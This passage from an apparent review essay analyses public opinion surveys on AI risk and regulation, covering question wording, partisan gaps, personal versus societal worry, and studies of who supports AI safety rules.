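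Support for a slowdown is just as hard to track over time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that development needed to slow. The two polls came from different pollsters, surveyed different populations and used different wording. The three main 2026 polls on the pace of AI have the same problem. In January, 59 percent of registered voters polled by Fox thought AI was moving too quickly. The share was 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 percent in a September AP-NORC poll. Nothing else in the polls suggests that alarm peaked in spring and then subsided, as these three figures would if read as a trend.

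More people support AI regulation in general than support a new agency to carry it out, so polls taken close together can give very different results. In November 2022, a Harris poll for the research organization MITRE found that 82 percent of American adults favoured government regulation of AI. Two months later, Monmouth asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55 percent were in favour and 41 percent against.

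### Britain, the European Union and Asia

Worry about AI varies widely between countries. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 how they felt about AI's growing role in daily life, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. In a British survey from late 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier.

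The European Commission's Eurobarometer of spring 2024 found that 84 percent of EU citizens agreed that AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Hardly anyone would oppose careful management, so the figure is little evidence of which rules Europeans would accept or what they would give up for them. The seven-country conjoint study by Lundgren and Tallberg is a better guide to support for the same proposals in different countries. All these surveys predate the alarms of autumn 2026, so they cannot show whether opinion abroad changed along with opinion in America.

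### How much depends on the wording

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It affects polls on AI. In the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs in the United States, the balance of opinion shifts when people are asked about opposing a slowdown instead of supporting one. A made-up example shows how to correct for this. Suppose 70 percent of people agree with the statement "I support slowing AI down", and 45 percent of a similar sample agree with "I oppose slowing AI down". If everyone must agree or disagree, the two figures should add up to 100, but they add up to 115. The simplest explanation is that 15 percent of people agree with either statement. Subtracting them from the 70 percent leaves 55 percent who definitely favour a slowdown. That is about 65 percent of the people with a definite view, which is still a majority but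 a smaller one than the original 70 percent.

People sometimes give survey answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) covered a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in which 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 64 percent thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task. At least a quarter of respondents must have called both likely. They may have agreed out of habit or not made up their minds. In a video about its own voter poll, the magazine The Argument described public opinion on AI as still forming "in real time".

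People can agree with two seemingly opposed statements about AI without being confused. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21 percent therefore agreed with both statements, which could well both be true.

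The choice of alternatives can affect poll results even more than acquiescence does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, in which many questions forced people to choose between two policies. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66 to 21 percent. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with safety rules rather than one without them. Someone who saw only the first result in each pair would think Americans wanted these bans.

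This probably explains an apparent contradiction between two other polls. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers could show that advanced AI was safe. Eleven months later only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose a halt to the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Support for a pause is unlikely to have halved while concern was rising. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and many who would accept a pause seem to prefer slowing down.

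The AI Policy Institute's highest figures came from questions that offered no competing policy. In agree-or-disagree questions, 86 percent of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Across eight other questions, some of which set one approach against another, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The form of the question is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that almost nobody has a motive to oppose an off switch. Respondents did not have to consider how such a switch would work, who could use it, or what would happen to a hospital that relied on the system.

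Most of these questions don't mention the measures' drawbacks. Quinnipiac did tell respondents that independent standards might slow development, and only 9 percent were opposed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports another question that included a drawback. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" makes the first option sound better, but the lead is too large for that word alone to explain.

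Both questions place the burden on AI companies or on the country, but neither mentions what respondents would pay. People who accept slower development in the abstract might object to paying $10 a month more for software they use every day. Quinnipiac's results don't distinguish people who would gladly pay that from people who support standards only because they expect to pay nothing.

Pollsters can also explain the dispute before asking for an opinion. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that others reject these concerns. The answers are better informed, but they come from people who have just read a briefing, which most voters have not.

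### How AI ranks among other issues

People can sincerely support a safety measure but rarely think about it. When Navigator asked Americans in October 2026 to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21 percent included AI. About as many chose crime or taxes, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent jobs and the economy, and 41 percent health care. AI also ranked low among people's concerns in a June 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI risk.

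Americans have quickly come to see AI as a more important issue. The share who put it among their top five issues rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. The rise coincided with public warnings about rogue AI agents. Over the same ten months, the share wanting more regulation rose by only six points. Most Americans already wanted regulation, but they came to care more about it during 2026.

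There is little sign that growing personal fear caused this change. Between March and September 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives went from 55 to 53 percent, a difference well within sampling error. This is roughly what the impersonal impact hypothesis predicts, but the two figures come from different pollsters. The people who moved AI up their lists might also be a minority who did come to feel more personal danger, offset in the overall figure by others who became less fearful.

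Even if AI ranks in the top five, it may not decide votes. Just before the midterms, 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This is consistent with Buchanan's 1 percent, since a voter can prefer one candidate's stricter AI rules but vote for the opponent because of grocery prices. Neither figure measures how many votes AI changed among otherwise undecided voters.

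### Democrats and Republicans

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 2026. These figures count only the strongest answer, so some of the gap may be between people who are very worried and those who are fairly worried. Other polls from 2026 show smaller partisan differences, and some show the reverse. The figures on strict regulation come from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

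| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (CBS News) | 74% | 56% |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% |
| Want AI strictly regulated (Rutgers University) | 62% | 57% |
| Support mandatory safety testing before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% |
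| Support national-security testing by the government (AI Policy Institute) | 56% | 65% |

The parties disagree much more about how dangerous and how fast AI is than about what to do. The AI Policy Institute's sample included only about 340 Republicans, so party differences of five or six points in its survey could be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in early spring and again in summer, and also found little polarization. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, called this particularly striking because the parties are so divided on almost everything else.

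Party loyalty affects some opinions about AI. In late 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans, while overall confidence had hardly changed. Some people were probably expressing confidence in whoever was in charge, since experience of AI is unlikely to have impressed Republicans and disappointed Democrats by almost the same amount. Similarly, 57 percent of Trump's "MAGA" supporters trusted the federal government to regulate AI in January 2026, compared with 36 percent of all voters in the Fox poll.

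The theory of symbolic attitudes predicts that party will also shape views of regulation once leaders take opposite sides. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, but majorities of Republicans still think it is developing too fast and want more regulation. Party matters more when a measure involves a long-standing dispute, such as the one over international cooperation. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

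Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI, although one Quinnipiac result seems to favour the Democrats. In its September poll of registered voters, 42 percent thought the Democratic Party would handle AI better, 29 percent chose the Republicans, and only 13 percent volunteered that there was no difference. In the same month, AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The samples differ, but the results most likely diverge because many people who doubt both parties will name one unless the question offers another option.

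Perceived danger could strongly affect whether a person wants AI regulation, even though Republicans are less worried than Democrats and want it almost as often. Suppose that thinking the risks very serious makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to want strict regulation. YouGov's 24-point party gap in that belief would then create a gap of only about 7 points in support (0.24 × 30 = 7.2). Rutgers found a gap of 5 points on strict regulation, and Navigator found 13 on more regulation.

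## Surveys comparing worry for oneself with worry for society

### How wide the gap is

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February whether AI would affect society for better or worse over the next 20 years, and then how it would affect them personally. Forty percent expected a negative effect on society and 16 percent a positive one. For themselves, 31 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one.

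In most groups, more people expected AI to have a negative effect on society than on themselves. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48 percent expecting a negative effect on society and 37 percent on themselves. The figures were 35 and 28 percent among people aged 65 and over, 43 and 33 percent among Democrats, and 37 and 29 percent among Republicans. Asian Americans were the most optimistic group and had the smallest gap, at 24 and 20 percent.

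Surveys with other questions have found wider gaps. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) reports a December 2022 survey of 11,004 adults about AI in the workplace, and Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives the wording. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an October 2025 survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society.

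| Survey and answer | For others | For oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2022: AI at work will have a major impact | 62% (workers generally) | 28% |
| Pew Research Center, 2022: AI at work will hurt more than it helps | 32% (workers generally) | 15% |
| Travis M., 2025: high concern about AI's effects | 55% (society) | 35% |
| EIG: AI is a threat | 42% (jobs) | 24% (own career) |
| Gottfried and colleagues, 2026: AI will have a negative impact | 40% (society) | 31% |

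The questions and samples differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The personal figures for 2022 are low partly because 21 percent of the sample had retired, and workplace AI will hardly affect retirees.

Because percentages for a whole sample could conceal people who worry more about themselves than about society, Travis M. compared each participant's two answers. Forty-three percent were more concerned about society, 54 percent were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4 percent, or about ten people, were more concerned about themselves. The average difference was half a point on a scale that ran up to 5, so answers that differed were typically about one step apart. Some of the 54 percent may also have been more concerned about society, since anyone who chose the top answer for both counted as equally concerned.

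The participants were online volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for the country. But if people who worry only for themselves are anywhere near this rare, they will be hard to study. Nearly everyone who worries for themselves worries at least as much for society, and either worry could explain why they want AI regulated.

### Worry about AI in general

Clearer Thinking also asked participants how concerned they were about 16 specific issues. They were most concerned about misinformation, including deepfakes, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth and was the only other issue close to these three. The next eleven were so close together that their order means little: concentration of power, autonomous weapons, handing over control to AI systems, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality, people passing off AI's work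 as their own, superintelligence, low-quality content, and relationships with AI companions. The possible suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

The top of the list includes both scams, which harm individuals, and authoritarian control, which threatens a whole society, so it does not favour either kind of danger. Participants also did not say whom they were worried about, so someone who rated scams highly may have been thinking of a parent.

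People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others. In *Study Report*, the longer account of the same research, Travis M. reports an average correlation of 0.48 between two concerns, and a single underlying factor that accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This is some evidence against the idea that concern comes mainly from personal vulnerability. An illustrator has more to fear from plagiarism than from autonomous weapons, and a pensioner more from scams than from job loss. If such differences mattered most, the concerns would be less closely related. However, some of the correlation may arise because some people choose high numbers whatever the question.

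Demographic traits explained only 8 percent of the variation in overall concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned than others. Age, income, education, political views and self-rated knowledge of AI made no clear difference. But income and age are poor measures of vulnerability to AI, and the analysis did not include occupation or job security, which would have been better measures.

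Vivid detail did not make much difference either. A random half of the participants read longer descriptions of the 16 issues, with examples such as scammers cloning a child's voice to get money from a parent. Their average concern was 0.14 points higher than the other half's on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

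### Whether the gap is a mistake

It is tempting to call the gap unrealistic optimism, but the economist George Ford argues that its size alone cannot show this. Ford analysed the answers of 5,145 workers in the survey of December 2022. Among them, 71 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 40 percent expected one on themselves. He then estimated what he calls the *translation rate*, which is how much more likely workers are to expect a major impact on themselves if they expect one on workers generally. In its simplest form the equation is

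personal = *θ* × societal + age, income, industry and so on + error.

Each of the two judgments is 1 if the worker expects a major impact and 0 otherwise, and *θ* is the translation rate. Ford estimated *θ* at about 0.45, so a worker who expected a major impact on workers generally was about 45 percentage points more likely to expect one on herself than a similar worker who did not.

A rate of 1 would mean that people's expectations for themselves fully matched their expectations for others, and 0.45 looks like wishful thinking by comparison. But a rate below 1 can arise when nobody is wrong. Imagine 1,000 workers who all know exactly what AI will do to their own jobs. It will transform 380 of the jobs and leave the others much as they are. Seven hundred of the workers consider this a major impact on workers generally, and 350 of them hold jobs that AI will transform. The other 300 do not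 consider it major, and 30 of them hold such jobs. The translation rate is

350/700 − 30/300 = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4,

even though every worker has judged her own prospects perfectly. Ford makes the point in general terms. Without the other variables, *θ* is the covariance of the two judgments divided by the variance of the societal one. It falls below 1 whenever workers' real exposure differs in ways that their views of the whole labour market do not reflect.

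Some of the differences between people do look realistic. Among workers with the same expectations for society, those aged 65 and over were 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves. Most of these older workers were probably right, since the question covered the next 20 years and they are likely to retire during that time. Workers in information technology were about 16 points more likely than workers in hospitality to expect a major personal impact. *What is Work For?* (2026) similarly reports that 40 percent of white-collar workers think AI is at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Both differences between occupations fit what AI systems can currently do.

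Many people also don't know how AI will affect them, which is different from believing they are safe. In the 2022 survey, the share who thought AI at work would hurt more than it helped was 17 points lower for themselves than for workers generally, but the share who thought it would help more than it hurt was only 3 points higher. Most of the difference was in "not sure" answers, which 38 percent gave for themselves and 22 percent for workers generally. In the 2026 survey, optimism and uncertainty contributed about equally to the difference.

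The comparison with "society" is also hard to interpret, because AI could damage a society without harming most of its members directly. Someone who expects deepfakes to corrupt elections can consistently think AI will be bad for the country and neutral for their own life. Even with job losses, if one worker in five loses a great deal and the other four gain a little, most workers will be right to expect a better outcome for themselves than for workers as a whole.

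A comparison with close peers is a better test of optimism. *Other People's Problems*, an abstract for a conference in August 2026, describes surveys that ask music industry workers about the threat AI poses to their own jobs and their colleagues' jobs, and undergraduates about the threat to their own and other students' academic skills. The hypothesis is that both groups will rate their own risk lower, a pattern the abstract tentatively calls *comparative AI optimism*. A retired carpenter may well be safer than the average American, but if musicians on average rate their own risk below their colleagues', some of those ratings should be wrong. The ratings could still be accurate if the musicians who took part are more successful than their colleagues. The abstract reports preliminary support for the hypothesis but gives no figures, and data collection was not finished.

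### Whether using AI closes the gap

Ford's main interest was in how the translation rate changes when workers know AI better. Experience should raise the rate if it makes the danger more vivid, and lower it if workers use it to reassure themselves. To find out, he added frequency of use to the equation:

personal = *θ* × societal + *λ* × heavy use + *δ* × (societal × heavy use) + age, income, industry and so on + error.

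The translation rate is now *θ* for light users and *θ* + *δ* for heavy users. Ford also weighted the light users to match the heavy users on average in age, income, industry and other traits. He estimated *θ* at 0.400, *λ* at 0.002 and *δ* at 0.103. The percentages below are the predicted shares of workers who expect a major impact on themselves.

| | Expect no major impact on workers generally | Expect a major impact on workers generally | Translation rate |
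|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 8.6% | 48.7% | 0.40 |
| Heavy users | 8.8% | 59.1% | 0.50 |

In one passage Ford gives the rates as 0.49 and 0.59, but those are the percentages in the second column. The increase is about 0.1 either way, which is too large to be chance. He concludes that experience makes the danger more vivid, and that most workers feel safe only because they have not used AI much. If he is right, more people should worry for themselves as AI spreads.

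This conclusion is doubtful because both questions were about how much impact AI would have, good or bad, which Ford calls "concern". A programmer who expected AI to double her income would count as personally concerned. Among all adults, 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves, while 15 percent thought AI at work would hurt them more than it helped. So at least 13 percent of adults expected a major impact on themselves but did not expect to be worse off overall.

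The measure of use is weaker still. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the survey asked for "just your impression" of how often respondents interacted with AI. Ford counts those who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly" as heavy users. In a quiz later in the same survey, the correct examples of AI included spam filters, playlist recommendations and fitness trackers. Someone who had never given AI a task but knew that it sorted her email could therefore count as a heavy user.

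Later answers to the same question suggest that it measures something other than use of AI tools. The survey took place less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By February 2024, 23 percent of American adults had used it, but the share who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day had fallen from 28 to 22 percent. Ford's result may show only that people who notice AI around them are more likely to expect it to affect them.

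Heavy users may also differ from light users in ways that Ford could not measure. AI may be more likely to change their jobs, so their expectations would reflect greater danger rather than a clearer view of it. They may also use AI more because they already think it matters for their work. Ford acknowledges both possibilities. He found the same increase when he let every other trait affect the translation rate too, but his eleven broad industry categories are a poor guide to which workers do tasks that AI can do.

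Surveys of AI use and perceived threats seem to contradict him. In EIG's survey, workers who did not use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own careers, and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs in general. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports a similar difference in a survey by the AI company Anthropic, in which 54 percent of people who used AI daily at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all.

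These results are compatible with Ford's, because a translation rate does not measure how many people are worried. Suppose 60 of 100 non-users fear for workers generally, and 30 of those 60 also fear for themselves. Among 100 users, suppose 30 fear for workers generally, and 18 of those 30 also fear for themselves. If nobody else fears for themselves, the translation rate is higher among users (0.6 versus 0.5), even though fewer of them fear for themselves. Ford does claim that heavy use leaves societal concern unchanged, but his equation cannot show this because it uses societal concern only to predict personal concern.

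In the EIG figures, as in Ford, the gap is narrower among users. If the 18 and 31 points are simple differences between the two groups, about 32 percent of users and 63 percent of non-users saw a threat to jobs, while 18 and 36 percent saw a threat to their own careers. The gap would then be 14 points among users and 27 among non-users. But it was narrower because users were less worried about both jobs in general and their own careers, not because they had come to see themselves as victims.

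*What is Work For?* finds that people who actively used AI at work rated their own jobs as 0.28 standard deviations more open to automation, but rated the threat to society 0.17 standard deviations lower. This pattern appears in Denmark and especially in India. It is plausible, because a translator who uses AI every day can see how much of her work it does and may also find it less sinister than the news suggests.

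None of these surveys shows that using AI changes people's views. EIG suggests that AI's limitations reassure people who try it, but people who feel threatened by AI may avoid using it. Pessimism about other things, such as believing that good jobs are hard to find or that America no longer values hard work, accounted for 45 percent of the variation in fear for one's career that EIG's model explained. Use of AI accounted for 37 to 38 percent, and traits such as age, income and occupation for 16 to 17 percent. Researchers would need to follow the same workers from before they start using AI, or give a randomly chosen group access to it, to find out whether using it makes people feel safer.

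### What scales of "AI threat" measure

Psychologists often measure perceived threat by combining answers to several questions into a score. Some of these scales cover threats to the respondent. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* (Liang and Du, 2026) defines perceived AI threat as the belief that AI may harm one's own opportunities, career, status or the value of one's abilities. One of the five statements in its scale is that AI "may reduce my future employment and career development opportunities". The paper distinguishes this from a generally negative attitude to AI, which could rest on doubts about ethics or reliability. For example, a plumber who thinks AI art is theft might strongly dislike AI without feeling personally threatened by it.

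Liang and Du gave the scale to 548 students at Chinese universities, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. The average score was 3.5 on a 1-to-7 scale, slightly below the midpoint. Feeling threatened was clearly different from feeling nervous about using AI tools, since the estimated correlation between the two was only about 0.3 after allowing for measurement error. But the questionnaire did not measure general dislike of AI, so only the definition and the wording of the statements distinguish threat from dislike.

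The strongest overall predictor of feeling threatened by AI was having more tasks than one could reasonably manage. Students who thought AI-related changes were outside their control also felt more threatened. A high threat score may therefore partly reflect a heavy university workload. The students, who were volunteers, were surveyed only once, so feeling threatened by AI could also lead students to take on extra work to keep up.

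Other scales with "threat" in their name don't specify who is threatened. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, tested a translation of a scale in which people rate how threatening they find AI that recognizes, recommends, predicts or decides in lending, recruitment and medicine. In two Chinese samples, of 654 and 1,483 adults, people who found one of these functions threatening in a given field tended to find the others threatening too. Their scores were only weakly related to general anxiety, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.19. A loan applicant who fears that a computer will refuse her a mortgage can get the same score as a wealthy man who thinks automated lending is unfair to the poor.

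## Surveys that test who supports regulation

The evidence that personal danger leads people to support safety measures is mixed. People who expect AI to hurt them choose safety-first rules more often than people who expect it to help them. But the link disappears or reverses when researchers measure vulnerability in other ways, such as by a person's occupation or by how many jobs in that occupation they expect AI to replace.

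### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg made the widest comparison, surveying people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read a few sentences about the benefits and dangers of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, then chose between proposals in a conjoint experiment.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. Who made the rules and whether they were national or international mattered much less, with differences of about 3 points each. In 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim. In the rest, people chose safety about 61 percent of the time ((0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) ÷ 0.57) and innovation about 39 percent.

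The difference was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. It was 3 points in India and 1 in China, which could be due to chance. It varied little by subject, at 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare. Most people are far more likely to encounter AI at work than on a battlefield, so if they were mainly protecting themselves, one might expect safety to matter most in the workplace. But they may give more weight to a small chance of being killed than to a larger chance of losing a job.

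Before respondents made their choices in each area, Lundgren and Tallberg asked them how much AI in that area would affect them personally. Those who expected any effect then said whether it would be mainly positive or negative. In all three areas, people who expected a negative effect preferred safety more strongly than those who expected a positive one.

This comparison leaves out people who expected equal good and bad effects, as well as those who expected no effect, who never answered the second question. It compares only people who expected harm with people who expected to benefit, and the difference between them could arise because those who expected to benefit want innovation. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety is chosen by 65 percent of people who expect harm, 55 percent of those who expect to benefit, and 65 percent of those who expect no effect. Expecting harm would then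 add nothing to the preference for safety, although the first two groups would still differ by 10 points.

Respondents who saw AI as a risk to society also preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg analysed perceived risk to society separately from perceived personal risk, so their results do not show whether personal risk matters among people who see the same risk to society. In the Clearer Thinking survey, nearly everyone who worried for themselves worried at least as much for society. The people in the seven countries who expected personal harm may therefore have chosen safety out of concern for others.

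### Who wants AI regulated at all

Lundgren and Tallberg found the following differences in general support for AI regulation, on the scale from 1 to 7, between people who matched on the other traits in their regression.

| Groups compared | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| See AI as a risk to society, rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| See AI as neither, rather than an opportunity | −0.21 |
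| Aged 65 or over, rather than 18–34 | +0.60 |
| High education, rather than low | +0.66 |
| High income, rather than low | +0.62 |
| Managers and professionals, rather than people outside the labour force | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Skilled non-manual workers, rather than people outside the labour force | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Manual workers, rather than people outside the labour force | −0.09 (could be chance) |

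Seeing AI as a risk made about as much difference to support for regulation as being well educated or well paid. People with good qualifications and high incomes may well have jobs that AI can do, but they also have more savings and more options if they lose those jobs. They would be unlikely to want regulation most if helplessness were the main reason for wanting it. People who saw AI mainly as an opportunity also wanted regulation slightly more than people who saw neither risk nor opportunity. Some of the people who saw neither may have had no opinion and picked the middle answer to both questions.

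Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that occupation made no difference because concern about losing jobs to AI is widespread. Such concern may instead have little to do with why people want regulation. The three occupational groups are too broad to show which explanation is right, since translators and surgeons are both professionals but face very different risks of losing work to AI. However, people outside the labour force, who have no job to lose, wanted regulation as much as similar people in work, which is some evidence for the second explanation. This analysis was exploratory, as the researchers had not specified it before collecting the data.

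Another exploratory analysis compared 1,632 people who had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. So the kind of people who most want AI regulated are less insistent that the rules should put safety first. Self-interest could explain this if they expect to gain from innovation, but so could what they have read or whom they work with.

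### Workers who expect AI to replace people like them

A September 2023 survey in Germany and Spain produced a result that fits poorly with the self-interest explanation. Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, asked about 1,430 people in each country whether they supported "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. In Germany, 62 percent supported it and 10 percent opposed it, compared with 64 and 12 percent in Spain.

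Respondents also estimated what percentage of workers in their own occupation AI would replace within ten years. Those who gave higher estimates supported strict oversight slightly less, with a correlation of −0.16 in both countries. The relationship weakened when Vesely and Kim controlled for age, income, attitudes to new inventions and other traits. It was only marginally distinguishable from chance in Spain, but remained clear, though small, in Germany, with a coefficient of −0.11 (on a scale where 1 would mean that support moved fully in step with the estimates).

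Vesely and Kim offer two possible explanations. Workers may think that strict oversight would make AI more trustworthy, so that employers would adopt it faster. Or they may want laws about job losses and see safety rules as a distraction. Both explanations assume that people think quite carefully about policy. The payroll clerk's reasoning is a simpler explanation for why fear of replacement would not increase support. She has no selfish reason to want oversight of AI research if she will lose her job with or without it.

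This would explain a correlation of zero, but not a negative one. Another possible explanation is that the estimates partly measure admiration for AI. A programmer who expects AI to replace half her colleagues may be excited by its capabilities and dislike anything that would hold it back. Respondents estimated how many workers AI would replace, not how bad that would be for themselves.

However, Vesely and Kim also asked how AI would affect respondents' own economic well-being in ten years, from a large reduction to a large improvement. This question separated good effects from bad, but there was no clear difference in either country between the support for stricter oversight among people who expected AI to make them poorer and among those who expected it to make them better off.

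Generosity was a better predictor. People who said they were willing to share without expecting anything in return were more supportive of oversight in both countries, as were older people and people who avoided risks. In Germany, so were people willing to give something up now for a later benefit. The result for generosity fits the idea that people want oversight for society's sake, although people who like to describe themselves as generous may also like to give responsible-sounding answers about AI. None of these relationships was strong. Together, all of Vesely and Kim's measures accounted for 10 percent of the variation in support in Spain and 13 percent in Germany.

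### Wanting rules and wanting stricter ones

Fear may affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want rules at all. *Understanding support for AI regulation* illustrates this with a Bayesian network built from a German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023. Such a network is a diagram in which arrows link related answers, with tables showing how likely each answer is given the answers that point to it. In the paper's main network, an arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to people's view of the planned European Union rules, and another from that view to support for legal requirements for AI.

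About 90 percent of people supported legal requirements. The figure was 93 percent among those who thought the EU rules were not strict enough, 92 percent among those who thought them appropriate, 88 percent among those who didn't know and 73 percent among those who thought them too strict. Weighting these four figures by how common each view was at each level of fear gives the last column below. For people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, for example, the calculation is

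0.478 × 93.4 + 0.353 × 92.2 + 0.088 × 72.9 + 0.082 × 87.6 ≈ 91 percent.

| Fear that AI will become uncontrollable | Think EU rules are not strict enough | Implied support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 88% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 89% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 90% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 91% |

The most fearful people were almost three times as likely as the least fearful to want stricter EU rules, but only about three percentage points more likely to want legal requirements. The calculation assumes that fear is related to support only through views of the EU rules, as the arrows roughly imply. When nine in ten people give the same answer, there is little variation for fear to explain. Someone who feels perfectly safe can still want AI companies to obey some law, just as most people want restaurants to.

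The finding that 48 percent called the EU rules too lax is weaker evidence than it appears, because 77 percent of respondents had not heard of the rules before the interview. Many of them presumably knew almost nothing about the rules and may have called them too lax to express a fear of AI.

### Benefits, values and politics

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that tested self-interest from the other direction, by asking who expected to benefit from AI. In May 2021, 3,524 American adults said whether AI would benefit them personally and whether it would benefit society. They then said whether AI should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it.

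People who expected to benefit were much more willing to see AI used, but their views on management and regulation differed little from other people's. General values mattered more, including individualism, a preference for equality, aversion to risk and suspicion of new technology. The full statistical model accounted for 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing the links from expected benefit to support lowered this to 19 percent, while removing the links from values lowered it to 8 percent.

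Several groups' views also differed from what vulnerability would predict. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see it used, but they also supported regulating it less. People with high incomes or analytical jobs expected more personal benefit and supported regulation more. Someone could consistently hold both of these views, since regulation might make a technology they like safer or more widely accepted.

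The study is limited as a test of personal danger because expecting little benefit from AI is different from expecting harm. A retired carpenter, for example, may expect AI neither to help nor to harm him. Respondents also hardly distinguished between benefit to themselves and benefit to society, so the survey could not separate self-interested reasons from concern for society. In addition, the survey took place before ChatGPT, when most people had little direct experience of AI.

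In *BSA 42*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) cite this American study as evidence that ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does. Ideology played a smaller role in their own British data. They asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 76 percent chose laws and regulations, compared with 70 percent of the most right-wing third. Income and digital skills were more strongly related to the answers than political views were.

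The left and right differed more about the dangers than about laws, where the gap was only 6 points. For example, 62 percent of left-wing respondents and 44 percent of right-wing ones worried that robotic care assistants would lead to job losses, a gap of 18 points. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the figures were 48 and 37 percent, a gap of 11 points. Much of the demand for laws must therefore come from people who do not share the left's concern about jobs.

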